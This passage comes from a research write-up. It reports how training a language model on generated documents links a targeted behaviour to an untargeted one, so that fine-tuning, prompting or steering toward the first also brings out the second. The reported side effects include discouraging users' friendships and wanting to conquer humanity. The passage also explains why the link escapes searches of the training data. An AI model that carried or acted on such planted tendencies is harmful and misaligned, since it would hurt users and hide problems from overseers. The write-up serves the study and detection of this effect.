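3. They asked ten questions about each behavior, sampled ten answers to each, and had an LLM judge count the answers that showed it.

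The untargeted behavior appeared in 23% to 93% of answers after both steps, depending on the character and on which of two models was used. It appeared in none of the answers after either step alone. In one case, a model was first trained on text about Ducky, a character who explains science like a playful rubber duck and tells users to let their friendships fade. The second step trained the model only to explain science in that style, but because of the first step, its answers also began to include the advice about friendships.

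They then replaced the second step with prompting or steering toward the targeted behavior. These results are for Qwen 3.5 9B, and the steering figures are the highest over many layers and strengths.

| Targeted behavior | Untargeted behavior | Prompting | Steering | Steering, overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 56% | 60% | 70% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity | 47% | 90% | 80% |
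| Explaining like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | 45% | 70% | 60% |

Neither prompting nor steering brought out the untargeted behavior in the model that was not trained on the documents. The steering percentages are rough, since each is based on one greedy answer to each of ten questions, at the best of many settings, but luck doesn't explain why the effect was absent in that model.

For the last column, Hahm and colleagues removed the untargeted behavior's direction from the steering vector, but the side effect remained. As in Ong and colleagues' map of steering side effects, the angle between two vectors poorly predicted how steering one behavior would affect the other.

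Fine-tuning, prompting and steering a model to like owls all made it like acacias too, although liking owls doesn't imply liking acacias. Comparing these methods with each other therefore wouldn't have exposed the side effect. Only comparison with a model that lacked the document training showed where it came from, and people who download a finished model seldom have such a version.

The links were fairly specific. When Hahm and colleagues trained the model to prefer cats or eagles instead of owls, or made similar substitutions for the other characters, the untargeted behavior appeared in at most 10% of answers. The documents may have taught the model some of this specificity directly, because the instructions for generating them stated that anyone who prefers another animal to owls also prefers another tree to acacias. Ordinary text rarely describes a link so fully, and Hahm and colleagues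 leave open whether the effect occurs in realistic training data.

The two behaviors also did not have to appear in the same document. When one set of documents linked the rubber-duck style to discouraging friendships, and another linked discouraging friendships to recommending whisky, training on the style alone led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers. Searching the training data for documents that mention both the style and whisky would have found none.

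Further training to suppress the untargeted behavior before the second step kept it at 0%, but that requires knowing which behavior to suppress. Prompting is an easy way to look for it. Before fine-tuning a model toward some behavior, a researcher could prompt the model for that behavior, score its answers on a long list of other behaviors, and compare the scores with those of an unprompted model. This can only find behaviors on the list.
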